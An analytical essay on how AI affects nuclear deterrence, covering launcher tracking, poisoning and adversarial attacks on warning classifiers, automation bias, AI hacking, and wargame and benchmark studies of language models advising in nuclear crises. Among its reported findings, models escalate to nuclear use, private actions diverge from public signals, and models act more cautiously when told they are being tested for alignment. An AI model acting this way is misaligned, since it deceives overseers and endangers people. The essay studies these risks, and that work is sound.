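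These measures make a disarming strike unlikely to succeed, but they also make a crisis more dangerous. Moving nuclear weapons around a country with active militant groups raises the risk of theft. Pakistan would also have a reason to fire early, and India, knowing this, would have a reason to fire even earlier. Clary and Narang add that India no longer stores all its warheads separately from its missiles and could probably fire some within minutes, so Pakistan might see no preparations before an attack. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls their evidence for a shift in Indian strategy circumstantial but worth taking seriously, and Pakistani planners may act without waiting for better evidence.

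India's submarines are safer from Pakistan than Pakistan's launchers are from India, but they are few, and an enemy may have only one at sea to find. How well a submarine can hide depends partly on the range of its missiles. The K-15 missile on India's first such submarine, the *Arihant*, reaches about 750 kilometres, so the submarine must stay fairly close to its target. The K-4, still in development when Clary and Narang wrote, has a range of 3,500 kilometres. Since the area within range grows with the square of the distance, the K-4 could give a submarine up to 22 times as much sea to hide in, less any land in that area. AI would have to make searches far more effective to cancel that gain.

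Pakistan is unlikely to find India's submarines by itself, though the eight Chinese-designed submarines it is buying might help it search. In *India-Pakistan Deterrence Is Not About Counting Submarines*, Fornasiero (2026) argues that India's fleet does not cancel Pakistan's deterrent, which rests on dispersed missiles and aircraft. She adds that the Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile, also complicates Indian planning. A Pakistani submarine carrying it would be hard to find at sea but easy to hit in port, where most of Pakistan's fleet would be in peacetime.

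The United States is far more capable of finding China's missiles. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* examines whether a proposed American system of radar satellites could follow the DF-31, a truck-mounted nuclear missile. Li doubted that it could if China took fairly simple countermeasures, but thought the American arsenal was large enough that the missiles might not survive. Neither government could be fully confident of the outcome of an attack, which deters an American president from ordering one but also worries Chinese planners.

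China has since become harder to disarm by building silos and adding warheads. The silos are in known places and American warheads are accurate, so the silos protect China mainly by using up American warheads or by letting it launch missiles on warning of an attack. Having different kinds of forces also helps against AI in particular, because a flaw in camouflage that exposed every missile truck would not help find submarines. The attacker would need several methods to work at the same time. Pakistan's forces are less varied, and North Korea's are probably even less so.

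For the hidden weapons themselves, AI mostly worsens an old problem. Decoys, movement and a mix of forces still work, though small states pay more for them and run greater risks.

### An AI lead as a reason to attack

A state might attack long before anyone had found its launchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI breakthroughs that could undo nuclear deterrence, including a "transparent ocean", software that pinpoints mobile launchers, and a missile defence that stops all retaliation. It argues that merely pursuing such a breakthrough could tempt rivals to strike first. Strategists call this a preventive attack, meaning one that starts a war now to avoid being at a rival's mercy later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent.

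*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the country that builds it first will not rule the world, because its rivals can still threaten to destroy it. It also argues that if AGI does threaten deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, whoever is ahead. They might give more officers the power to launch, or set weapons to fire automatically.

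Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to become the normal response to a threatening AI project, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would hack the project or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres, and fear of this would restrain everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and could disrupt it. Precedents for such sabotage include cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, and Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War.

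A lagging state's decision whether to act against the leader's AI can be written much like Schelling's. Let *q* be the chance that the AI will end the laggard's ability to retaliate, *L* the loss if that happens, and *C* the expected loss from acting now. Acting makes sense when *C* < *q* × *L*. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could bring nuclear retaliation, so *C* is enormous and *q* would have to be close to 1. *C* is much smaller for quiet sabotage. If it is a twentieth of *L*, sabotage makes sense once the laggard believes *q* is above 5 percent. But the leader could discover the sabotage and mistake it for an attack on its military networks, which may run in the same buildings.

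Cold War fears about missile defence followed much the same logic, because even an unfinished shield might one day make a first strike safer. Clary and Narang recount that some American officials doubted Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a national missile shield, would ever succeed, but supported it because it would push the Soviet Union into expensive countermeasures. The motive for preventive war is even older. The philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed it against the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

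An AI lead is harder for a rival to observe than a missile shield. Radars and interceptor bases take years to build, and satellites can photograph them, so the superpowers could count them and limit them by treaty. Winter-Levy points out that better software for analysing existing intelligence could be almost invisible to outsiders. A rival might miss a real breakthrough, or suspect one that had never happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression that an adversary can locate one's weapons might undermine deterrence.

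AI also has far more uses than a missile shield. A rival state could answer a shield by building more warheads, but it has no obvious counter to a research lead that might produce better sonar one year and cheap interceptors the next. Most of what it would want to destroy belongs to companies that also run search engines and office software. Some governments have given up missile-defence sites, but giving up a lead in AI would mean giving up a large part of the economy.

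The incentive is old, but one of the remedies works much less well for AI. Counting weapons could calm fears about missile defence, but nobody has an equally good way to count algorithms. This is a stronger reason to think AI creates a new problem than AI-assisted tracking is. But the difference from earlier problems is limited, because an AI lead threatens an arsenal only through things like satellites, undersea sensors and interceptors, many of which outsiders can see.

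The precedents are also less alarming than they first appear. Nobody acted on Russell's proposal, and the United States left China's programme alone. Of the states whose nuclear programmes were sabotaged, only North Korea had nuclear weapons at the time. Winter-Levy suggests that leaders would also hesitate because they know what nuclear war would look like and can only guess what losing an AI race would mean. A frightened government might still decide that losing the race was the greater danger.

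Pimpale doubts that a leading state would accept a treaty limiting its satellites or interceptors, because only the weaker side would gain. But if an AI lead invites attack, the leader gains too, because a rival that trusts its own submarines and launchers to survive has much less reason to attack the leader's data centres.

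## Corrupted data, opaque outputs and human trust

Hidden missiles deter an enemy only if the people who command them can tell when an attack has begun. An enemy that cannot find the missiles might try to corrupt the information those people receive. Governments have faced this danger since the first radars. But software that learns from data gives an attacker new ways to cause errors and makes the errors harder to trace, which is the strongest argument that AI creates new problems for deterrence.

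### Rules that nobody wrote

If a refinery fire sets off rule-based warning software, an engineer can find the line of code responsible and change it. A learned classifier has no such line, because its developers instead label thousands of recordings "missile" or "not a missile" and run a training procedure that adjusts millions of numbers inside the classifier until its labels mostly match theirs. The classifier may end up relying on the shape of the exhaust plume, or on an accident of the recordings, such as most of the launches having taken place in clear weather. Tests on more recordings measure how often it is wrong, but they won't reveal that it relies on clear weather if the new launches also took place in clear weather.

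The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* describes many AI systems as black boxes that offer "little or no insight into how decisions are made". An officer who wants to know why a classifier has reported a missile may therefore get no useful answer.

Human experts can be opaque too. A radar operator with 20 years' experience may be unable to explain why an echo looks wrong. But colleagues know how reliable the operator has been, and they can ask another operator, who may disagree. Running a second copy of a classifier does not provide an independent check, because it gives the same answer to the same data.

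Suppose five officers each misjudge a certain kind of signal 20 percent of the time, independently of one another. A majority will be wrong only about 6 percent of the time, whereas five copies of a classifier with the same error rate will all be wrong at once 20 percent of the time. The real gap is probably smaller, since officers who trained together make some of the same mistakes, and copies at different sites receive data on an object from different angles.

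### Poisoning, spoofing and adversarial inputs

An attacker can corrupt what such software reports in several ways.

- *Data poisoning* is tampering with the examples from which the software learns.
- *Spoofing* is sending a sensor or receiver a false signal that passes for a real one.
- An *adversarial input* is an image or signal that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained classifier mislabels it.

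The best-known adversarial input comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. They took a photograph that a classifier had correctly labelled "panda" with 58 percent confidence and changed its pixels by amounts too small to see. The classifier then labelled it "gibbon" with 99 percent confidence.

Their explanation was that many tiny changes add up. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight of size *w*, positive or negative, and adds up the results to get a score for "gibbon". Random noise of size *ε* pushes the score up at some pixels and down at others, so most of it cancels, and the total change is typically about *ε* × *w* × √*n*. Someone who knows the weights can make every change push the score up, for a total of *ε* × *w* × *n*. That total is √*n* times as large, or nearly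 400 times as large for a small colour photograph with about 150,000 values.

Real classifiers are more complicated, but the calculation shows why a system that has worked through years of bad weather and sensor noise might still fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. The three researchers also noted that an altered picture often fools other classifiers, including ones trained on different examples, so an attacker may not need a copy of the one in use. Fooling a warning radar would still be much harder than fooling a classifier with a photograph. The attacker could not edit the radar's data directly and would have to create a pattern that still worked despite distance and weather, on equipment whose details are secret.

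Most of this has precedents. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States worried about non-nuclear threats to its nuclear weapons even before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Spoofing is the closest to its missile-age counterpart, radar deception, which bombers had already used in the Second World War by dropping strips of foil that filled radar screens with false echoes. The World Economic Forum's *Threats to the cybersecurity of nuclear weapons* (2018) lists spoofing, jamming and data manipulation as ways to make leaders doubt their communications, and all of them work against ordinary software. The usual protection, checking one kind of sensor against another, still works.

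Data poisoning can cause errors, as a faulty chip can, but it is harder to find and fix. Technicians could find and replace the chip behind the American false alarms of 1980. A poisoned classifier has no broken part to replace, so its developers would have to find the corrupted examples, possibly among millions, and retrain it. They might also have no reason to look, because a poisoned classifier can pass every test until it receives the particular signal the attacker chose.

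Adversarial inputs are a kind of camouflage that, unlike the ordinary kind, can fool machines without fooling people. A photo of a panda altered to mislead a classifier still looks like a panda, so an analyst who saw it would catch the classifier's mistake at once. But armed forces want AI largely so that analysts don't have to look at every picture, which means such mistakes could go unnoticed.

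Governments also worried in the missile age that an enemy might alter messages between a radar and its headquarters. Authentication codes guard against this by showing that a message came from the radar and that nobody changed it on the way, but they cannot show that a classifier at the radar identified the object correctly.

The wish to deceive an enemy's warning system is old, and a second, different kind of sensor is still a good protection, as long as the same classifier does not interpret both. Inspection has become less effective because engineers often cannot trace an error in learned software to a part, a line of code or a person, as they could with older systems. Fortunato adds that such interference blurs the difference between a technical fault and a hostile act. A government that cannot tell which it is facing may assume the worst. This problem is new, but narrower than talk of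 AI "hallucinating" a war suggests.

### How far people trust the machine

A corrupted output does little harm if the people who receive it reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Both too much and too little trust in automated systems have contributed to fatal accidents. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute this partly to errors in the software that tracked and identified aircraft, and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to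 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected what it reported.

Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment in 2022, and *International Studies Quarterly* published the final paper in 2024. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. A human analyst or an AI then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and in most rounds participants could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

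People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These figures are only indirect evidence of automation bias, because they count changes made after both good and bad advice, and changing an answer after good advice is sensible.

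In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure errors, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9 percent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent, according to the paper's statistical model.

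Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four out of nine rounds included AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it. The paper counts 516, so its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

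The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser came with an assurance of extensive testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in general, but it would not protect the cadets from poisoned software, which can pass its tests and come with the same assurance.

Serving personnel in Israel were also wary of AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments. These had 2,015 participants in total, according to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information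 removed the difference.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), one of the three researchers reports no evidence of automation bias but warns against relying too much on a single study. The experiments compared how readily people approved strikes, not how well they caught mistakes. If explanations make people accept AI advice more readily, they help when the advice is good, but a plausible explanation of a corrupted output could lead people to accept bad advice.

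Only one of these studies involved officers of higher rank. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in imaginary military AI systems. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 for fully autonomous systems. Lushenko applies the results to strategic decisions, but the scenarios described an army using new technology in a large war. He also accepts that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

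Together, the experiments are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers simply do what a computer tells them, but they are less reassuring about armed forces as organisations. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the staff will make mistakes however sceptical they are. They think this distinction between individual judgement and official policy matters in Gaza, where, according to early reports, Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets suggested by a system called Lavender. They think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

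### What a reviewer can catch

In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, one of the identifying features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their error count because nobody could tell from the picture whether the advice was right. A nuclear alarm could easily resemble these rounds. The cadets' low error rate shows that people can catch a machine's mistake within seconds when they can see the evidence, but it is a poor guide to what they would do without that evidence.

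Human review is therefore useful mainly when the reviewer has another source of information and time to consult it, as American officers did in 1979. Otherwise it slows the process without adding a check.

A more accurate classifier can also make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Suppose an old system errs in one case out of 100 and its reviewers miss 10 percent of the errors. A new system errs one-tenth as often, but its reviewers have relaxed and miss half of the errors. The errors that get past review then fall only by half, from one in 1,000 cases to one in 2,000.

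| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the system | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of mistakes that reviewers miss | 10% | 50% |
| Accidental mistakes that get through | 1 in 1,000 cases | 1 in 2,000 cases |
| Chance that a mistake caused by an attacker gets through | 10% | 50% |

The new system is safer against accidents, but its low error rate doesn't protect against an attacker who knows how to fool it. Against such an attacker, it is five times as dangerous as the old system because its reviewers have relaxed. Operators of older machines could also become complacent, but complacency is more dangerous with learned software because an attacker may be able to cause an error that almost never happens by accident.

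The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls human control over nuclear use necessary but insufficient. A government could formally meet this requirement with an officer who has nothing to check the AI's output against. A better standard would be how many errors the officer catches. Armed forces could measure this by inserting known errors into exercises and testing officers with and without access to the raw sensor data.

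They would also need people who understand the data. Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence in War* predicts that AI will increase the need for military staff who can decide what data to collect and what to predict, because military problems are ambiguous and reliable data is scarce.

### AI hacking and nuclear command

An attacker usually has to break into a computer system before poisoning training data or inserting a false track into a radar network. AI became much better at breaking into systems in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. By May, some cybersecurity specialists thought the alarm over the model had been overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

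*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a vulnerability, or weakness in software, from developing an exploit, which turns that weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure exploit development. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months.

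The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models to secure software, so some of the increase may have come from searching harder. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, and raised four false alarms.

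Britain's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. That raised the implied growth from nearly threefold a year to nearly sixfold, and Mythos Preview then exceeded the faster trend.

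More people will also be able to use such tools. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reports a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and interprets it to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities out of hostile hands. Wider access makes it more plausible that a third party could try to set two nuclear rivals against each other.

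All of this evidence comes from ordinary software, such as web browsers and operating systems, and from simulated networks. Inferring a danger to nuclear command from it assumes that nuclear systems have similar flaws, that an attacker can reach them, and that the attacker can change what commanders see without anyone noticing. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes remote access and covert control as extremely difficult to achieve.

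Isolation gives nuclear command systems only partial protection, though the usual reply to these fears is that the systems are isolated, old and redundant. Isolation keeps out an attacker who works only over the internet, but suppliers and careless staff provide other ways in, and newer equipment is often less isolated. CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* gives the example of the F4 version of France's Rafale, a heavily connected aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Inkstick's podcast *Can You Hack a Nuke?* is right that modernisation is making systems more connected, but it overstates the change when it describes a move from isolated floppy-disk systems to a world where everything is online.

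Isolating a system from networks also does little to stop some attacks on machine-learning software. A warning radar has to receive signals from outside, so an enemy can try to spoof it or fool its classifier without network access. The classifier's training data and updates also come from outside, and an attacker could corrupt them before they reach the isolated system.

Old software is protected against data poisoning because it has no training data to corrupt, but its age helps less against ordinary hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* lists dams, reactors and power supplies among the infrastructure at risk, and notes that much of it runs on outdated software. The comparison is imperfect, because attackers can often buy and study the software that runs a power station but would find it much harder to get a copy of a nuclear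 command system.

Redundancy is the best part of the reply to these concerns, provided the backups differ from one another. If three radar sites run the same classifier, a power cut at one leaves the other two working, but an input that fools the classifier could fool all three.

An attacker may be able to make a crisis worse without controlling a nuclear system, because hidden intrusions can leave two governments with different ideas of who is stronger. A state that has found a way into a rival's network cannot reveal it as a deterrent, as it could a new missile, because the rival would close it. If India had secretly found a way to delay Pakistan's launch orders, for example, it might treat a Pakistani nuclear threat as a bluff when Pakistan, unaware of the intrusion, meant it.

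This danger does not depend on AI, though AI could make such intrusions more common. Researchers also disagree about how cyber operations affect nuclear stability, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes current theories as contradictory. For example, where conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same networks, the risk that a cyberattack will hit both might make governments more cautious or lead them into an unintended nuclear war.

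Khan is most concerned about attacks on systems close to nuclear command, such as shared communications. Leaders who think someone has manipulated their warning data might act quickly because they fear losing the ability to act at all. She suggests that India and Pakistan informally agree to leave these systems alone. They could also agree on a way to quickly tell each other what had fired, what had been spoofed and what their forces had misidentified. Neither could verify the other's restraint, since satellite images would not reveal a hidden intrusion. The information they exchanged would be easier to check, because each government could compare the other's account with its own sensor records if it had kept records that the AI had not filtered.

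## How language models advise in nuclear crises

Armed forces and foreign ministries are beginning to use language models for staff work, such as summarising reports and comparing options. Leaders cannot check a model's recommendation against a second sensor, as they can with a radar track. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay expects AI advice to come from many specialised models working together. Keay compares this to the way national security staffs already work, but faster and on a larger scale.

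If that is right, a language model does the work of a staff officer faster, and governments have long experience of questioning staff officers, seeking second opinions and learning over time whose judgement to trust. A model would be a new participant in deterrence if it had tendencies of its own that changed what a government did or that a rival had to take into account.

Early wargames suggested that language models might escalate crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models as leaders of invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive.

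### A tournament of 21 crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

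On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions, described only in words, ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Any nuclear-level move, even a signal, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

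Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Of 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", 77 (27 percent) led to de-escalation on the next turn. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. But he counts a threat as a failure if the opponent merely stayed where it was, which is often all that a deterrent threat is meant to achieve. A fair test would also measure how often opponents backed down without being threatened.

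Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other's signals as credible, took nuclear steps by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, and their game ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which gave each other low ratings, took nuclear steps on the first turn. The results of these three games vary too much to show how credibility affects conflict.

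There is better evidence about which actions opponents could believe a player would take. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted accordingly. Opponents learned that they could safely push further, and it lost all four such games against other models. At low levels of escalation, 84 percent of Claude's signals matched its actions. Between a nuclear demonstration and limited nuclear use, 70 percent of its actions were harsher than its signals.

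At least one side escalated to limited nuclear use or beyond in 95 percent of games. Full-scale nuclear attack occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe step, but an accident raised its move to a full-scale attack.

Accidents happened in 86 percent of games. Schelling advised telling the other side about an accident, and the models could have done so in their public statements. In several passages that Payne quotes, a model instead treats an accident as an opportunity. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote of a "madman" window, in which the opponent might expect it to escalate unpredictably.

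No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew under pressure. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models chose none of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne calls this pattern "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

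### What the game rewarded

The game's rules help explain the pattern. After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A hidden scale put all-out conventional war at 100, returning to the starting line at 0 and a symbolic concession at −5. Against an opponent at 100, a player at 80 faced a gap of 20, while a player who made the concession faced a gap of 105. A concession therefore always lost more territory that turn than staying at the same level of escalation.

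The prompts also encouraged escalation. One warned that backing down would set off a cascade of defections among allies, and another said that success required "decisive nuclear action". Threats against cities also gained much less territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models were not given the numbers behind this rule, but they were given the resulting changes in territory.

The rules still cannot fully explain the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 played under them with restraint and lost repeatedly when there was no deadline. With a deadline, it won six out of eight games and crossed the threshold for nuclear use in all eight, compared with 17 percent of games without one. If the deadline itself caused the change, a model's advice might be most dangerous between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, where there is the least time to decide. But the games with deadlines also had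 higher stakes, such as the survival of the regime, and Payne accepts that his design cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

### A benchmark of single questions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested advice more directly. The researchers, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, other states' nuclear programmes and whether to build a bomb. They then changed the countries and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

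Each escalation question offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Because the scenarios leave out real alliances, the researchers could put any of the nine nuclear-armed states in the same position. The table shows the share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear force.

| State advised | All eight models | Lowest model | Highest model |
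|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8% (Claude) | 55.0% (GLM) |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 8.9% (ERNIE) | 34.6% (GLM) |
| China | 12.3% | 6.4% (ERNIE) | 19.6% (GLM) |
| India | 11.2% | 6.0% (ERNIE) | 16.3% (GLM) |
| United States | 9.6% | 5.5% (Llama) | 12.6% (GLM) |

Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its escalation responses, and Claude never did.

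Some of the differences in the models' advice to different states may be justified. A nuclear threat fits Pakistan's policy, which allows first use, better than it fits India's. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences bias. But doctrine probably does not fully explain them, because the models' rates for North Korea ranged from 14 to 55 percent even though its doctrine was the same in each case.

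The North Korean figure may matter most outside North Korea, because American or South Korean analysts are more likely to ask a model to play Kim Jong Un than Kim's staff are to ask Claude for advice. The benchmark tested what models recommend, not what they predict. But if models also predict nuclear threats from North Korea three times as often as from the United States in the same position, these analysts could overestimate *p*, the probability of an imminent attack in Schelling's problem.

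The models' answers were also unstable. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. This is a strict measure, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time would score about the same. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options between runs, which may explain some of the variation. The more worrying result is that on 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

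An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could ask a model the same question until it recommended one. If the model recommends a threat a fifth of the time, asking five times gives a 67 percent chance of getting at least one such recommendation, which the official could then present at a meeting.

Caution in a crisis did not extend to arms control. Claude advised against arms-control cooperation in 54 percent of responses. When the state was India or Pakistan, the eight models together advised against it about three-quarters of the time. Those figures probably exaggerate the opposition, because the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option in a small sample, it was chosen in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

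### Why the studies disagree about the nuclear taboo

The nuclear taboo is the norm against using nuclear weapons, which no state has done since 1945. Jensen and colleagues think their results are consistent with the taboo, but Payne finds that the taboo did nothing to stop his models from escalating.

Part of the disagreement arises because Payne's figure is a share of games and the benchmark's is a share of choices. A game counts towards Payne's 95 percent if either side crosses the nuclear threshold even once, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice were independent and models chose nuclear use 0.7 percent of the time, the average across the benchmark's eight models, about one game in five would include nuclear use. At Gemini's rate of 1.9 percent, the highest in the benchmark, nearly half would. Payne's category also includes two steps at which a state threatens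 cities or prepares to strike them without necessarily firing anything. Even so, models would have to cross the threshold in about 9 percent of choices to reach 95 percent of games, so they seem to have been more aggressive in the tournament.

The tournament gave the models reasons for their behavior that were absent from the benchmark. In the tournament, an opponent retaliated, losses accumulated from turn to turn, and one side had to win. In the benchmark, the model answered one question, received no response, and had nothing to win.

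Asking models a single question does not by itself make them cautious, however. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to make one decision as adviser to a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt described an academic game in which the state's leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. Five of the nine models launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every version, including the one in which their side was already winning comfortably.

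GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which allows a rough comparison.

| Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Benchmark escalation questions | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses |
| Payne's games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent's board game, in English | Every run |

Whether GPT-5.2 respects the nuclear taboo depends on the task it has been given. A government that wanted to know how a model would advise its staff would have to test it with the questions, instructions and documents those staff would use.

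The wording of such a test can strongly affect its result. In a version of Touchent's game where a strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent did not test Urdu, Hindi, Chinese or Korean. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered every model's score and cut the average from 21 to 7. A model that looks cautious in an announced safety test may therefore be less cautious in actual use.

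Developers have replaced the models tested in the two nuclear studies, one by Payne and one by Jensen and colleagues, so the exact rates in those studies are out of date. Newer models may be more restrained, but Chupilkin tested some of them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and the results suggest that they still respond strongly to wording.

### From simulated advice to real decisions

Neither nuclear study observed a government using a model. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says that AI should not make nuclear decisions, and most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of them. A person would therefore have to accept a model's recommendation before it took effect. Automation bias might make leaders more likely to accept such advice, but a president could still reject a recommendation to make a nuclear threat.

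It is also unclear whether people would give better advice. The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often experts would recommend a nuclear threat for Pakistan in the same 76 scenarios, or how often they would change their minds if asked five times. The nearest comparison is *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four simulations, none of them about nuclear war. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the crises went on.

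Researchers do not yet know what causes language models to escalate. League and Dawson (2026) make this point in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, after running a wargame between AI players set in a long border dispute between two nuclear-armed nations. The cause matters for policy because better instructions might prevent escalation that comes from the rules of the game, but if it comes from the models' training text, a staff officer could not fix it by rewriting the prompt.

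Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that the danger lies mainly in the people receiving the advice. They say current AI could magnify leaders' psychological blind spots, speed up escalation and overload decision-makers with information. AI in this role resembles a staff officer who works faster but has a bad officer's faults, much like the Soviet VRYAN program.

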